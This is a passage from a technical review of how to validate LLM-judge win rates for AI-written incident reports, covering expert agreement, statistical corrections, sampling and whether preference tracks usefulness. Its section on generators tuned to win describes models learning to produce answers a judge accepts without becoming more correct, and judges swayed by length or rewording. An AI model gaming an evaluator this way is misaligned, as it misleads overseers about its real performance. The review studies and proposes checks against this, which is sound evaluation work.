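Okada and colleagues tested the judge on 40 real reports from factories, buildings and IT networks, and ten artificial ones. Usually three of five practitioners rated each report, scoring 10 to 15 checklist items on a five-point scale, which gave 755 item scores. The correlation between the judge's scores and the practitioners' average was about 0.6 with several judge models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

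MESSALA combines a quick assessment with a detailed one. The quick assessment alone gave marks that were too high. In one example, a newly replaced device had set off an alert, and the report attributed the unusual traffic to maintenance work that day. The quick assessment gave this explanation full marks because it was plausible. The explanation may have been true, but the report never showed which work had caused which traffic, a gap that the combined assessment identified.

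The correlation of 0.6 is weaker evidence that the judge can choose between two reports than it seems, because Okada and colleagues calculated it over all items and reports together. If nearly every report gave the time of the alert and hardly any listed lessons for the future, a judge that always scored the first item 5 and the second 1 would correlate well with the practitioners without distinguishing between any two reports. Also, all 40 real reports concluded that the alert was harmless, so the test can't show whether the judge would notice a report that wrongly blamed an attack.

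Even people found the checklist hard to apply consistently. In a trial on ten real reports, a practitioner and one of the researchers agreed on whether a report satisfied an item just over 60% of the time.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos*, three people, rather than a judge model, made blind comparisons of reports from three versions of a generator. They weighed factual correctness, readability and trustworthiness together, and the majority decided. The study doesn't describe them as accident specialists. Their choices put one version last and showed no significant difference between the other two, whereas the overlap scores ranked all three. Both methods put the same version last, but with only three versions that could easily be chance.

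These two studies and the incident studies discussed earlier each lack part of what a developer needs:

| Study | Human verdicts | Judge model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues, security summaries | Choice between two summaries | None |
| Dashcam videos | Choice between two reports | None |
| *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* | Checklist, and choice between two reports | Checklist only |
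| Okada and colleagues, security alerts | Scores on checklist items | Scores on checklist items |
| *TraceSIR*, failures of AI agents | Marks for each report | Marks for each report |
| *SLS-Bench*, software outages | One person's grades for 25 summaries | Grades for each summary |
| Kumar, disasters | One person's marks for information slots | Marks for information slots |

None of these studies compares a judge model's choices with experts' choices on the same pairs of incident reports, so none gives the agreement rate that a developer would want to quote next to a win rate.

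### How far the research-report results carry over

Several patterns from research reports probably apply to incident reports too, because they don't depend on the subject. The judge and the experts will agree less when two generators are close in quality, and they will agree more on the ranking of generators than on single pairs. Experts will weigh the criteria differently unless the developer tells them what to judge. The judge will pick a winner in some pairs that experts consider equal.

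The percentages are much less likely to carry over to incident reports. A research question often has several good answers, so experts can reasonably disagree about which is best. But an incident usually has a cause that the logs can confirm, so experts who have read the logs may agree with each other more often than the experts in Hwang and colleagues' study did. A judge without the logs would not improve in the same way, so the gap between judge and expert could be wider than in any of the studies of research reports.

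What the expert has seen also matters. In *CompareDR*, the reviewer received the question, the definitions of the criteria and the two reports, but not the sources. When Wu and colleagues withheld the results of the source checks from the judge, it still matched this reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs, and the checks made no difference to agreement. On the invented incident, an expert who read only the two reports might choose Report B for its detail, as the judge would, and both would be wrong. Only an expert who has the transcript and the database logs can show whether the judge was right, and Kramer's analysts had comparable evidence in the investigation record.

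## Correcting a win rate with a sample of expert verdicts

Experts can't read every pair of reports, but they can judge a sample of the pairs that the judge model has also judged. The developer can then measure how often the model errs in each direction and use those error rates to estimate the win rate that the experts would have given. Rogan and Gladen published the calculation in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models. The formulas carry over to incident reports, but the error rates measured in the experiments below don't, because those experiments used chat answers, exam questions and computer code.

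### The correction formula

Suppose that neither the experts nor the judge can call a tie. The calculation needs four quantities:

- *t*: the share of incidents on which experts prefer X's report, which is what the developer wants to know;
- *p*: the share on which the judge picks X's report;
- *q1*: the chance that the judge picks X when experts prefer X;
- *q0*: the chance that the judge picks Y when experts prefer Y.

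The judge can pick X rightly, when the experts prefer X too, or wrongly, when they prefer Y. Adding the two cases gives the judge's win rate:

*p* = *q1* × *t* + (1 − *q0*) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (*p* + *q0* − 1) ÷ (*q0* + *q1* − 1)

If the judge gives X a win rate of 0.60, *q1* is 0.80 and *q0* is 0.65, the experts' win rate for X is 0.25 ÷ 0.45 = 0.556, so X is still ahead, but by less. If *q0* is 0.55 instead, the experts' win rate is 0.15 ÷ 0.35 = 0.429, and Y is ahead. With the same verdicts from the judge, a ten-point change in one error rate reverses the winner.

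This is because the judge leans towards X. If experts preferred each generator half the time, a judge with rates of 0.80 and 0.65 would pick X 57.5% of the time, so a 60% win rate means experts prefer X slightly more than half the time. A judge with rates of 0.80 and 0.55 would pick X 62.5% of the time, so the same 60% means experts prefer X less than half the time.

When *q0* and *q1* are equal and above 0.5, the judge's errors move the win rate towards 50% but don't change which generator is ahead. Unequal rates can put the wrong generator ahead. Length bias makes the rates unequal if X writes longer reports, and so does self-preference if X belongs to the judge's model family. If the two rates add up to 1, the judge picks X equally often whichever report the experts prefer, so its verdicts contain no information about the experts' choice and the formula divides by zero.

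### When expert verdicts alone are more precise

The developer has to estimate *q1* and *q0* from the labelled pairs, and that uncertainty belongs in the margin of error. Suppose experts judge 90 pairs and prefer X in 50 and Y in 40. The judge agrees with them on 40 of the 50 and 26 of the 40, which gives rates of 0.80 and 0.65. On 300 other incidents of the same kind, the judge picks X 180 times, or 60%. Lee and colleagues use this variance:

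variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *q0*(1 − *q0*) ÷ *m0* + *t*² × *q1*(1 − *q1*) ÷ *m1*] ÷ (*q0* + *q1* − 1)²

Here *n* is the 300 incidents without expert verdicts, *m0* the 40 labelled pairs on which experts prefer Y, and *m1* the 50 on which they prefer X. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.0008, 0.0011 and 0.0010. Dividing their sum by 0.45² makes it about five times larger, and the 95% margin is 23.5 percentage points. The interval around the estimate of 55.6% therefore runs from 32% to 79%. Lee and colleagues also adjust the inputs for small samples, which widens the interval slightly, to 31% to 80%.

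The uncorrected 60% has a margin of only 5.5 points, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's errors. Judging more incidents wouldn't narrow the corrected margin much. With unlimited incidents, the first term would disappear and the corrected margin would still be 20 points.

The 90 expert verdicts also give an estimate on their own. Experts preferred X in 50 of 90 pairs, or 55.6%, with a margin of 10.3 points. In this example, that estimate is more precise than the one obtained by using the judge's 300 verdicts in the formula.

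Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than expert verdicts alone. If *q0* and *q1* are equal and the judge can assess unlimited incidents, both rates must exceed about 0.854. Even then, the correction does better only when the generators are fairly close. When both rates are 0.90, the experts' win rate must lie between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judge models tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so meeting the condition depends on the task as well as the judge.

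A noisy correction can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six chat models in 100 random splits of the data, with a tenth of the pairs labelled. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates matched the human ranking in 86 splits, but the corrected ones matched it in only 46. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates matched the human ranking in none of the splits and the corrected ones matched it in 37.

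Very small samples can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, applied the formula with a *q0* based on three labelled cases. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two sets of verdicts but doesn't need *q0* or *q1*. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled pairs and removes it from the judge's win rate on the rest:

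estimate = judge's win rate on unlabelled pairs + average of (expert verdict − judge's verdict) on labelled pairs

A verdict for X counts as 1 and a verdict for Y as 0. On the 90 labelled pairs, the judge gave X 54 wins and the experts gave it 50, so the average difference between the expert and judge verdicts (expert minus judge) is −4 ÷ 90, or −4.4 percentage points. Adding that to the judge's 60% win rate for X gives a corrected rate of 55.6%.

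Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimate always varies less than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect. They also recommend a refinement called PPI++, which gives the judge less influence when its verdicts are poor:

estimate = experts' win rate on labelled pairs + *λ* × (judge's win rate on unlabelled pairs − judge's win rate on labelled pairs)

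With *λ* at 1, this is the ordinary method, and with *λ* at 0 it ignores the judge. The best value in the example is about 0.36. All four methods give an estimate of 55.6% here, but their margins differ:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 90 expert verdicts alone | ±10.3 points |
| Correction formula | ±23.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±12.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±9.4 points |

PPI++ is the only method that improves on using the expert verdicts alone, and the improvement is small. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) restates a limit on all such methods that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt established in 2025. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', adding the judge's verdicts can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²). In the example *ρ* is 0.46, so the 90 labels are equivalent to at most 114 labels used alone,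 however many incidents the judge assesses. With evenly matched generators and a judge that is right 90% of the time, *ρ* is 0.8 and the limit rises to 2.8 times the number of labels.

A mediocre judge can therefore still save some expert time, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also argues, but the saving may be too small to notice. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other chat models, with about a tenth of the pairs labelled. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the correction formula and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The 41 to 49 labels in each comparison would alone have given an interval about 25 points wide by the ordinary formula, so the judges seem to have added little or nothing.

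#### What each method assumes

Prediction-powered inference assumes the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pairs in the comparison the developer wants to report. Suppose the 90 labels came from an older batch of incidents, on which experts preferred X only 30% of the time. With the same *q1* and *q0*, the judge would have picked X in 48.5% of that batch, an error of 18.5 points. Subtracting this error from the judge's 60% on the new incidents gives 41.5%, but the correct win rate is 55.6%.

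The correction formula would still give 55.6%, because it requires only that *q1* and *q0* stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its wider intervals. The formula suits a developer who wants to reuse old labels, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new reports.

### Why old error rates may not fit new reports

That condition often fails, because *q1* and *q0* describe how a judge treats two particular generators, and a new version of either generator can change these rates. A better generator may still name the wrong cause for some incidents but explain it more convincingly, so the judge accepts it more often.

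Li found this pattern in coding agents. Three judge models assessed code changes from 35 agent configurations, and software tests showed which changes worked. The judges accepted failed changes more often when they came from stronger agents, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. For 20 pairs of versions, Li then corrected the judge's score for the newer version using error rates measured on the older one. The correction raised the average error in the difference between versions from 3.8 points to 19.5.

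*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying a judge's error rates for one model to another can make a wrong conclusion look more certain. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 75% of Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the error rates for Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with labels for both models correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

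Li's and Fiedler's judges marked each output as right or wrong, but Chen and colleagues measured pairwise comparisons. In their study, GPT-4o-mini's *q0* was 0.74, 0.50 and 0.44 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with each of three opponents. Each figure comes from only part of a sample of 41 to 49 pairs, so chance may explain much of the spread. But the worked example shows that a ten-point error is enough to change the winner.

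The type of incident can matter as much as the generator. Suppose the judge's *q0* is 0.75 on software outages and 0.55 on network intrusions, and the labelled pairs on which experts prefer Y are split evenly between the two types. The measured *q0* is then 0.65. If the new incidents are all intrusions, the formula estimates X's win rate at 55.6%, when the correct figure is 42.9%.

Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on labelled pairs also hold for other pairs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to measure how well GPT-5.4 recognised similar pairs of items from peer reviews, then used the error rates to correct the results on 65,704 other pairs. Some of these paired two human-written items, a kind of pair the labelled set didn't include. The paper calls the assumption "plausible but untested". A developer can test it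 by having experts label a few dozen pairs from each new version, although a sample that small will reveal only a large change. Fiedler recommends publishing both error rates with their intervals, the number of labelled pairs and whether the rates came from the same models.

### Choosing pairs for the experts

The simplest sound method is to draw the pairs at random from the incidents in the evaluation. Picking the most interesting disagreements helps find faults in the judge, but the resulting error rates don't apply to ordinary incidents.

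Sampling equal numbers of pairs from each of the judge's two verdicts can bias the correction. Suppose experts label 54 pairs on which the judge picked X and 54 on which it picked Y. With the judge from the worked example, experts would prefer X in about 40 of the first group and 15 of the second. Calculating *q1* and *q0* directly from these pairs gives 40 ÷ 55 = 0.73 and 39 ÷ 53 = 0.74. The formula then gives X an expert win rate of 73% instead of the correct 55.6%. The error arises because the judge picked Y in half of the sampled pairs but picks Y in only 40% of all pairs.

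Weighting each group by its real share solves the problem without any error rates:

0.60 × (40 ÷ 54) + 0.40 × (15 ÷ 54) = 0.556

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend this kind of weighted average as a starting point. They sort pairs into ten bands by the judge's estimated probability that one answer is better, averaged over both orders. Experts label the same proportion of each band, and the developer averages their verdicts, weighting each band by its size. On chat preferences, sampling without the bands gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling with them. With the bands, the best possible linear correction from the judge's scores reduced the error by only another 1% to 3.5%.

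If a judge returns only a verdict, running it on each pair in both orders still sorts the pairs into three bands. In the earlier example of 100 incidents, X won both times on 48, Y won both times on 27, and the verdict changed with the order on 25. A developer with the budget for 40 expert verdicts would have experts label 19, 11 and 10 pairs from these bands, chosen at random within each. With enough labels, the developer can also divide the bands by type of incident.

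Collecting fewer labels on pairs where the judge is confident can reduce the error or increase it. When Liu and colleagues tried this with 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, the effect on the squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the rule cut the labels for the highest-scoring band from 25 to 5 because the judge was almost certain about those answers, yet people rejected 23% of them. Incident reports carry the same risk when they describe a false cause in plenty of detail.

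The developer should also choose the whole sample before seeing any expert verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier verdicts don't influence which pairs the experts judge next. When Liu and colleagues used a first round of labels to decide where to collect the rest, then averaged all the labels in each band, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

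### Ties and disagreements between experts

Dropping ties is easy, but the win rate then describes only the pairs on which people had a preference. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) dropped ties from about 55,000 human comparisons of chat answers and kept 39,716. In a comparison of two versions of the same generator, the ties may be the main finding.

Prediction-powered inference can handle ties without a new formula if each tie counts as half a win. If the experts call a tie and the judge picks X, the difference for that pair is −0.5.

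The correction formula has to be extended to handle ties, because *q1* and *q0* don't cover pairs that experts consider equal. Lee and colleagues replace them with a table of how often the judge returns each verdict for each expert verdict, and solve for the shares of wins, losses and ties together. The table has nine entries. If experts call only ten ties, three of those entries depend on ten pairs, and the result will be unstable.

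When experts disagree, it is unclear whose win rate the developer is estimating. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or have a fixed rule for settling disputes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that some items have more than one correct rating, and that how researchers collect and combine ratings affects which judge looks best.

For incident reports, the experts should first find out why they disagree. If one thinks a software update caused the deletion and another blames a wrong setting, they can check the logs and correct the mistaken verdict. If they agree on the facts but need different things from a report, both verdicts should stand.

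When several experts judge each pair, the developer can use either the majority's choice or the share of experts who prefer X, but should decide which before collecting the verdicts. If three experts split two to one in favour of X on every incident, X's win rate is 100% by majority and 67% by share. The majority figure is how often X would win a vote, and the share is how often a single expert would prefer X's report. Prediction-powered inference works with both, since the expert verdict for a pair can be 0.67 as well as 0 or 1. Three verdicts on the same incident still count as one labelled pair when calculating the margin of error.

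## Whether a higher win rate means a more useful report

A win rate measures preference, even when it matches the experts' own choices perfectly. A developer who reports that generator X beats generator Y usually wants to claim that X writes better incident reports, which help people fix the fault and prevent the next one. That conclusion depends on five premises, and the win rate alone supports none of them.

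### Five premises between the number and the claim

| Premise | How it could fail in the invented incident |
|---|---|
| The verdicts are stable | The judge picks whichever report comes first |
| The verdicts depend on content | The judge picks Report B because it is longer |
| The judge applies the experts' criteria | The judge rewards full headings, but the experts want the right cause |
| Experts prefer the more useful report | Experts without the logs choose Report B, and engineers then spend a day examining a software update |
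| The tested incidents resemble future ones | X wins on deleted tables, but most of the company's incidents are network failures |

The evidence on stability, content and criteria is mixed. The order and length of the reports influence many judges, and judges agree with experts less often when the two generators are close in quality. Researchers have studied the last two premises much less.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply terms from the social sciences to judge models. Stable verdicts are a matter of reliability. Three kinds of validity correspond to other parts of the argument:

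- content validity: the measure covers every relevant aspect of what it should measure, so a prompt that ignores the cause of an incident lacks it;
- convergent validity: the results correlate with another measure of the same thing, such as experts' verdicts;
- predictive validity: the results predict something observable outside the evaluation, such as how soon engineers fix the fault.

Chehbouni and colleagues report that early studies of judge models relied mainly on convergent validity, meaning agreement with human verdicts. They object that those verdicts may not be valid either, in which case matching them proves little. The tested incidents also need to be representative, because a measure that is valid for database failures can be misleading for network intrusions.

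A judge can also be reliable without being valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges keep their verdict after an edit that preserves the relevant content and change it after a small edit that alters that content. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored 0.319 on the second.

### Why preference may not track usefulness

Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with experts' scores, and experts' scores correlate at 0.7 with how useful the reports are. It is tempting to conclude that the judge's scores must track usefulness too. But the two figures only limit the third correlation to a range:

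0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51

The correlation between the judge's scores and usefulness could therefore be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. It could be near zero if the judge and the experts agree because both like clear writing, while the experts' scores correlate with usefulness because experts also recognise the right cause.

Research on the explanations that software gives its users shows that people do not always prefer what helps them perform best. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people performed much better with explanations they could act on than with ones that told them nothing useful, but they were equally satisfied with both. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites earlier work in which users preferred and trusted a decision aid that led to worse results. Neither paper concerns incident reports, and experienced engineers may be less easily satisfied by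 an explanation that tells them nothing useful.

Studies of incident tools often collect only opinions. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that summarises failures in Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines. In interviews, six on-call engineers said how they thought its summaries would affect the time they need to form a hypothesis. Their impressions are useful, but they are not measurements of that time.

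*Diviner* (2026) comes closer to measuring an outcome. It reports that the time from detecting an incident to bringing it under control was about 52% shorter when engineers used its AI system (95% interval 45.7% to 57.9%). However, engineers chose when to use the system, so the assisted incidents may have been easier or better staffed. The study also compares assistance with no assistance, so it can't show which of two reports is more useful. A developer could find that out only by giving engineers one of the two reports at random and measuring what they achieve with it.

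### The Insights Generator study

Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues ran such an experiment and also used a judge model and expert ratings. Their reports diagnose recurring failures across hundreds of runs of an AI agent, whereas an incident report usually covers one event. The two kinds of report are otherwise similar, since both give causes, evidence and proposed fixes.

In Insights Generator, several AI agents first read samples of the runs and propose explanations for the failures. Other agents then test each explanation against the whole collection, and only confirmed ones go into the report. Its closest rival, CC Subagents, divides the work similarly using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but its agents have no shared database of runs.

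The study used three sets of tasks: editing spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), answering expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam), and long assignments from law, banking and consulting (APEX-Agents).

#### The judge's verdicts

Claude Opus 4.6 compared the systems' reports in pairs, in both orders. The prompt's criterion was which report an engineer would find "more useful for actually fixing the agent", so the judge did not have to infer usefulness from accuracy and comprehensiveness.

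Insights Generator had an average win rate of 76.0% on the spreadsheet tasks and expert questions, and CC Subagents came next with 60.7%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because each covers comparisons with every system in the tournament. On the professional assignments, the rates were 88.9% and 77.8%.

GPT-5.4 then judged the same reports, and its rankings correlated with the Claude judge's at 0.99 for spreadsheets, 0.95 for expert questions and 0.77 for professional assignments. All the main systems ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so any self-preference by the Claude judge would have helped them about equally.

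#### The experts' ratings

Twelve experts rated every finding in one report from each of the two leading systems, 23 findings in all, without knowing which system produced them. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5 for Insights Generator and 4.22 for CC Subagents. Insights Generator scored 0.17 points higher on depth, and CC Subagents scored 0.14 points higher on correctness, the criterion closest to accuracy. None of the differences was statistically significant.

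The experts also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging all 12 ratings for each finding gave a more reliable score, but its estimated reliability was still only 0.60.

The near-tie doesn't necessarily contradict the judge. The experts saw one finding at a time, so they could not reward a report for selecting more important problems. The judge's scores on separate criteria were also close for the spreadsheet reports, at 1.20 and 1.12 out of 3. Part of the wide gap in win rates may come from counting a slightly better report as a full win each time. The peacebuilding study had a similar split between experts' checklist scores and their direct choices.

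#### What engineers achieved with the reports

For the practical test, Manglik and colleagues gave professional software engineers one of the two reports at random, without naming its source. The engineers had 90 minutes to improve the spreadsheet agent's prompts and code, or two hours for the agent that handled professional assignments. The improved agents then attempted tasks the engineers had not seen.

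| Tasks | Engineers per group | Unmodified agent | With the CC Subagents report | With the Insights Generator report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 6 | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Professional assignments | 8 | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

On spreadsheets, the report from the higher-ranked source led to a pass rate 14.2 points higher. The 95% interval is wide, from 3.6 to 24.8 points, because the groups were small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 924 ways to divide the 12 engineers into two groups of six, only 12 produce a gap at least this large in either direction.

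This is the best available evidence that a win rate can predict usefulness, but no group worked without a report, so we can't tell how much the engineers would have improved the agent on their own. The gap between the groups is more reliable than the rise from 27.0%, because the improved agents ran on a different model from the one whose failures the reports described. On a separate set of 50 practice tasks, the unmodified agent passed 44%.

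Everyone in a group also read the same report, so the experiment compares only one report from each system and doesn't show how much reports by the same system vary. The judge had compared other spreadsheet reports by these systems, which were based on a newer model's runs.

On the professional assignments, the 2.1-point gap is three tasks out of 144 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.053). Both systems won more often here than on spreadsheets, yet neither report changed the agent's performance much, so a generator can win most of its comparisons without writing a very useful report.

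### Higher win rates without better results

Other results in the same study suggest the opposite. Manglik and colleagues replaced the engineers with a coding agent. Over several rounds, the agent read a report, changed the program, collected new runs and received a new report. Another system in this test, RLM, analyses the runs by repeatedly calling a language model on parts of them.

The table gives two results for the professional assignments. One is from the round that scored best on a separate validation set, which is how a developer would choose a version. The other is from the round that scored best on the final test, which a developer could not know in advance.

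| What the coding agent received | Win rate, spreadsheets | Spreadsheet tasks passed | Win rate, assignments | Assignments solved, chosen by validation | Assignments solved, best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator reports | 70.3% | 84% | 88.9% | 28 of 144 | 42 of 144 |
| CC Subagents reports | 61.5% | 79% | 77.8% | 23 of 144 | 32 of 144 |
| RLM reports | 12.5% | 80% | 22.2% | 30 of 144 | 32 of 144 |
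| No report | – | 78% | – | 35 of 144 | 35 of 144 |

CC Subagents won far more comparisons than RLM, but its reports were no more useful to the coding agent. The unmodified program passed between 41% and 44% of the spreadsheet tasks. On those tasks, the agent did almost as well without a report as with one, so most of the improvement came from its own knowledge of how to write such programs.

For the professional assignments, Insights Generator leads only if we pick the best round afterwards, and it had seven rounds to pick from while each rival had four. With the round chosen by validation, the agent solved 28 assignments, fewer than the unmodified program's average of 30.8.

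These assignment results come from one trial per source, and the spreadsheet figures are averages of two trials. The unmodified program's score varied with a standard deviation of 2.6 assignments, so differences of two or three assignments mean little.

#### A cheaper model that won every comparison

When Insights Generator ran on GLM-5.3 Flash, an openly available model, its reports won every comparison against those from the four rival systems running on Claude Opus 4.6. They also beat the reports Insights Generator produced with Opus every time, on all three sets of tasks.

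GLM's reports had a perfect win rate, but they brought no measurable gain in the coding agent's results. The agent passed 83% of spreadsheet tasks with them, about the same as the 84% average with the Opus reports. On the professional assignments, it solved 28 with either set when validation chose the round. In the best round for each set, it solved 34 with GLM's reports and 42 with Opus's. GLM's reports were still good value, costing about $19 each for the assignments, compared with $174 for Opus.

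The contrast between win rate and usefulness is sharper with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Insights Generator won 75% of its comparisons against the four rival systems on the professional assignments, whether it ran on DeepSeek or Opus. In its best round, the coding agent solved 27 assignments with the DeepSeek reports and 42 with the Opus reports. When the round was chosen by validation, it solved 17 and 28, respectively.

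#### A larger budget

The researchers also limited how much Insights Generator could spend on analysis in each round. The win rates come from comparing its own reports with one another:

| Spending limit per round | Win rate, Claude judge | Win rate, GPT judge | Assignments solved, chosen by validation | Assignments solved, best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 12.5% | 0% | 33 | 33 |
| $25 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 27 | 34 |
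| $50 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 32 | 34 |
| None (about $174) | 87.5% | 75.0% | 28 | 42 |

Both judges preferred the more expensive reports, but the results stayed flat up to a $50 limit. With no limit, they jumped to 42, but again only in the best round.

The judges may have been right that the expensive reports were better. Those reports had more citations that led to real runs, for instance, and an engineer might have used the extra detail that the coding agent didn't. Usefulness depends on who reads the report and what they can do with it, so one test with one kind of reader can't settle which reports are more useful. Even so, a developer who paid more for a higher win rate would have gained little in this test.

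### What one average hides

The average can be misleading even when the verdict on each incident is valid. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) studied reports at Westermo, a Swedish manufacturer of network equipment that tests its devices every night. When a test fails, engineers search the logs of several devices for the cause. The researchers built two report generators on GPT-5.4, one with a single AI agent and one that divides the work among several.

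Six practitioners rated reports on two real failures for correctness, reasoning, realism of the proposed fix, clarity, usefulness and trust. The single agent had the higher median rating on all six criteria for the first failure, and the group of agents had the higher median on all six for the second. For usefulness, the group's median was 1.5 points lower on the first failure and 2.0 points higher on the second. The average difference is 0.25 points, and if the better-rated report wins, each generator has a win rate of 50%. Someone who saw only the average and the win rate might conclude that the choice of generator made no difference to the reader.

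The reversal may be due to the particular reports the practitioners rated rather than the failures themselves. They rated one fixed report from each generator on each failure, and repeated runs did not always reach the same conclusion, so another pair of reports might have produced a different winner. The correctness ratings are also opinions, because nobody had independently established the true causes.

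In a group discussion, the practitioners explained why the reports' usefulness varied so much. They needed little help with familiar failures but expected the reports to help with unfamiliar ones, or to help less experienced colleagues. They often valued the log entries a report had found even when they rejected its conclusion. They might want the cause first for a meeting, but they preferred to start with the evidence when investigating.

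They also warned that a plausible error can still mislead an engineer who has put the report aside. If a report calls something normal, one said, "you might not even think about looking there". In the invented incident, Report B could draw attention away from the setting in this way. A judge that balances errors against helpful details may give too little weight to the hours an engineer spends looking in the wrong place.

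#### Comparing the lead with its spread

A developer can check whether an average lead is likely to hold for different kinds of incident. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) reports such a check for methods that locate the cause of a software failure but don't write reports. It compares each method's average lead over another with the standard deviation of that lead across the systems tested. Of 15 leads larger than their standard deviation, 14 held on every system, while six of the eight smaller leads reversed on at least one.

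Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. With three systems, for example, if the average lead is more than about 1.15 times its sample standard deviation, the lead can't reverse on any of them. The comparison is still useful because published averages rarely come with a standard deviation.

Suppose two evaluations each test X against Y on equal numbers of three kinds of incident:

| | X's win rate, evaluation 1 | X's win rate, evaluation 2 |
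|---|---|---|
| Software outages | 70% | 85% |
| Data losses | 66% | 70% |
| Network intrusions | 62% | 43% |
| Average | 66% | 66% |
| Lead over 50% | 16 points | 16 points |
| Spread of the lead | 4 points | 21 points |

Both developers would publish 66%. A customer who mainly suffers intrusions should choose X based on evaluation 1, but would probably do better with Y based on evaluation 2. With 30 incidents of each kind, chance alone would produce a spread of about 9 points, so small differences between the rows don't matter.

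A lead that holds for every kind of incident in the sample can still fail to hold on new data. When Hu and colleagues repeated 18 comparisons on a second collection of failures from the same applications, six reversed. Five of the six involved one method that performed poorly with a type of disk measurement missing from the first collection. A report generator could have the same problem when a company adds a new kind of log.

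### Generators tuned to win

Developers keep the changes that raise a generator's win rate, and some train their models directly on a judge's verdicts. Either way, the generator adapts to the judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

An experiment by Manglik and colleagues shows one such incentive. They had Claude Opus 4.6 check each finding in four Insights Generator reports against up to three of the runs the finding cited, then deleted the findings the model rated unsupported. The deletions lowered the win rate of all four reports. One report's win rate fell from 42.5% to 20.0% after it lost two of its nine findings. In direct comparisons, the judges preferred the original reports to the shortened ones in 13 of 16 rounds. The check may have rejected some sound findings, but a developer who cared only about the win rate would have no reason to run it.

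Tuning can also raise one score while lowering another. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write missing sections of academic papers. Judge models that saw each pair in both orders preferred the generated sections to the expert-written ones in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that training on such verdicts would make the writing worse, and instead derived scoring criteria from examples of expert writing.

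The researchers then trained a model on the new criteria. On a scale where the human text scores 10, its score rose from 8.1 to 11.0 on the criteria used in training but fell from 10.4 to 7.0 on a second set. Further training that included the second set brought that score back to 10.4. In a blind test on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. Tuning can therefore produce better writing when the criteria are good, although 18 comparisons by the people who developed the method are limited evidence.

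A higher win rate is most likely to mislead when the judge can't check the facts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on mathematics problems using a judge without reference answers. The judge accepted a growing share of their answers, but the models did not answer correctly more often. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar case in which changing the wording but not the substance greatly increased the pass rate.

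In the invented incident, a generator might accurately write that the logs do not yet show the cause. If that report loses to Report B, tuning on that result trains the generator to name a cause whether or not it has found one.

Zhou detected the problem with a check hidden from both the judge and the model. A developer of incident reports can do the same by keeping some incidents with confirmed causes out of tuning and counting how often each new version of the generator names the right cause. If the win rate rises from version to version while that count stays the same, the generator is probably learning to produce what the judge rates highly, not to find causes more accurately. Zhou also found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. A judge of incident reports would need the logs to do that.

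### Win rates as a screening tool

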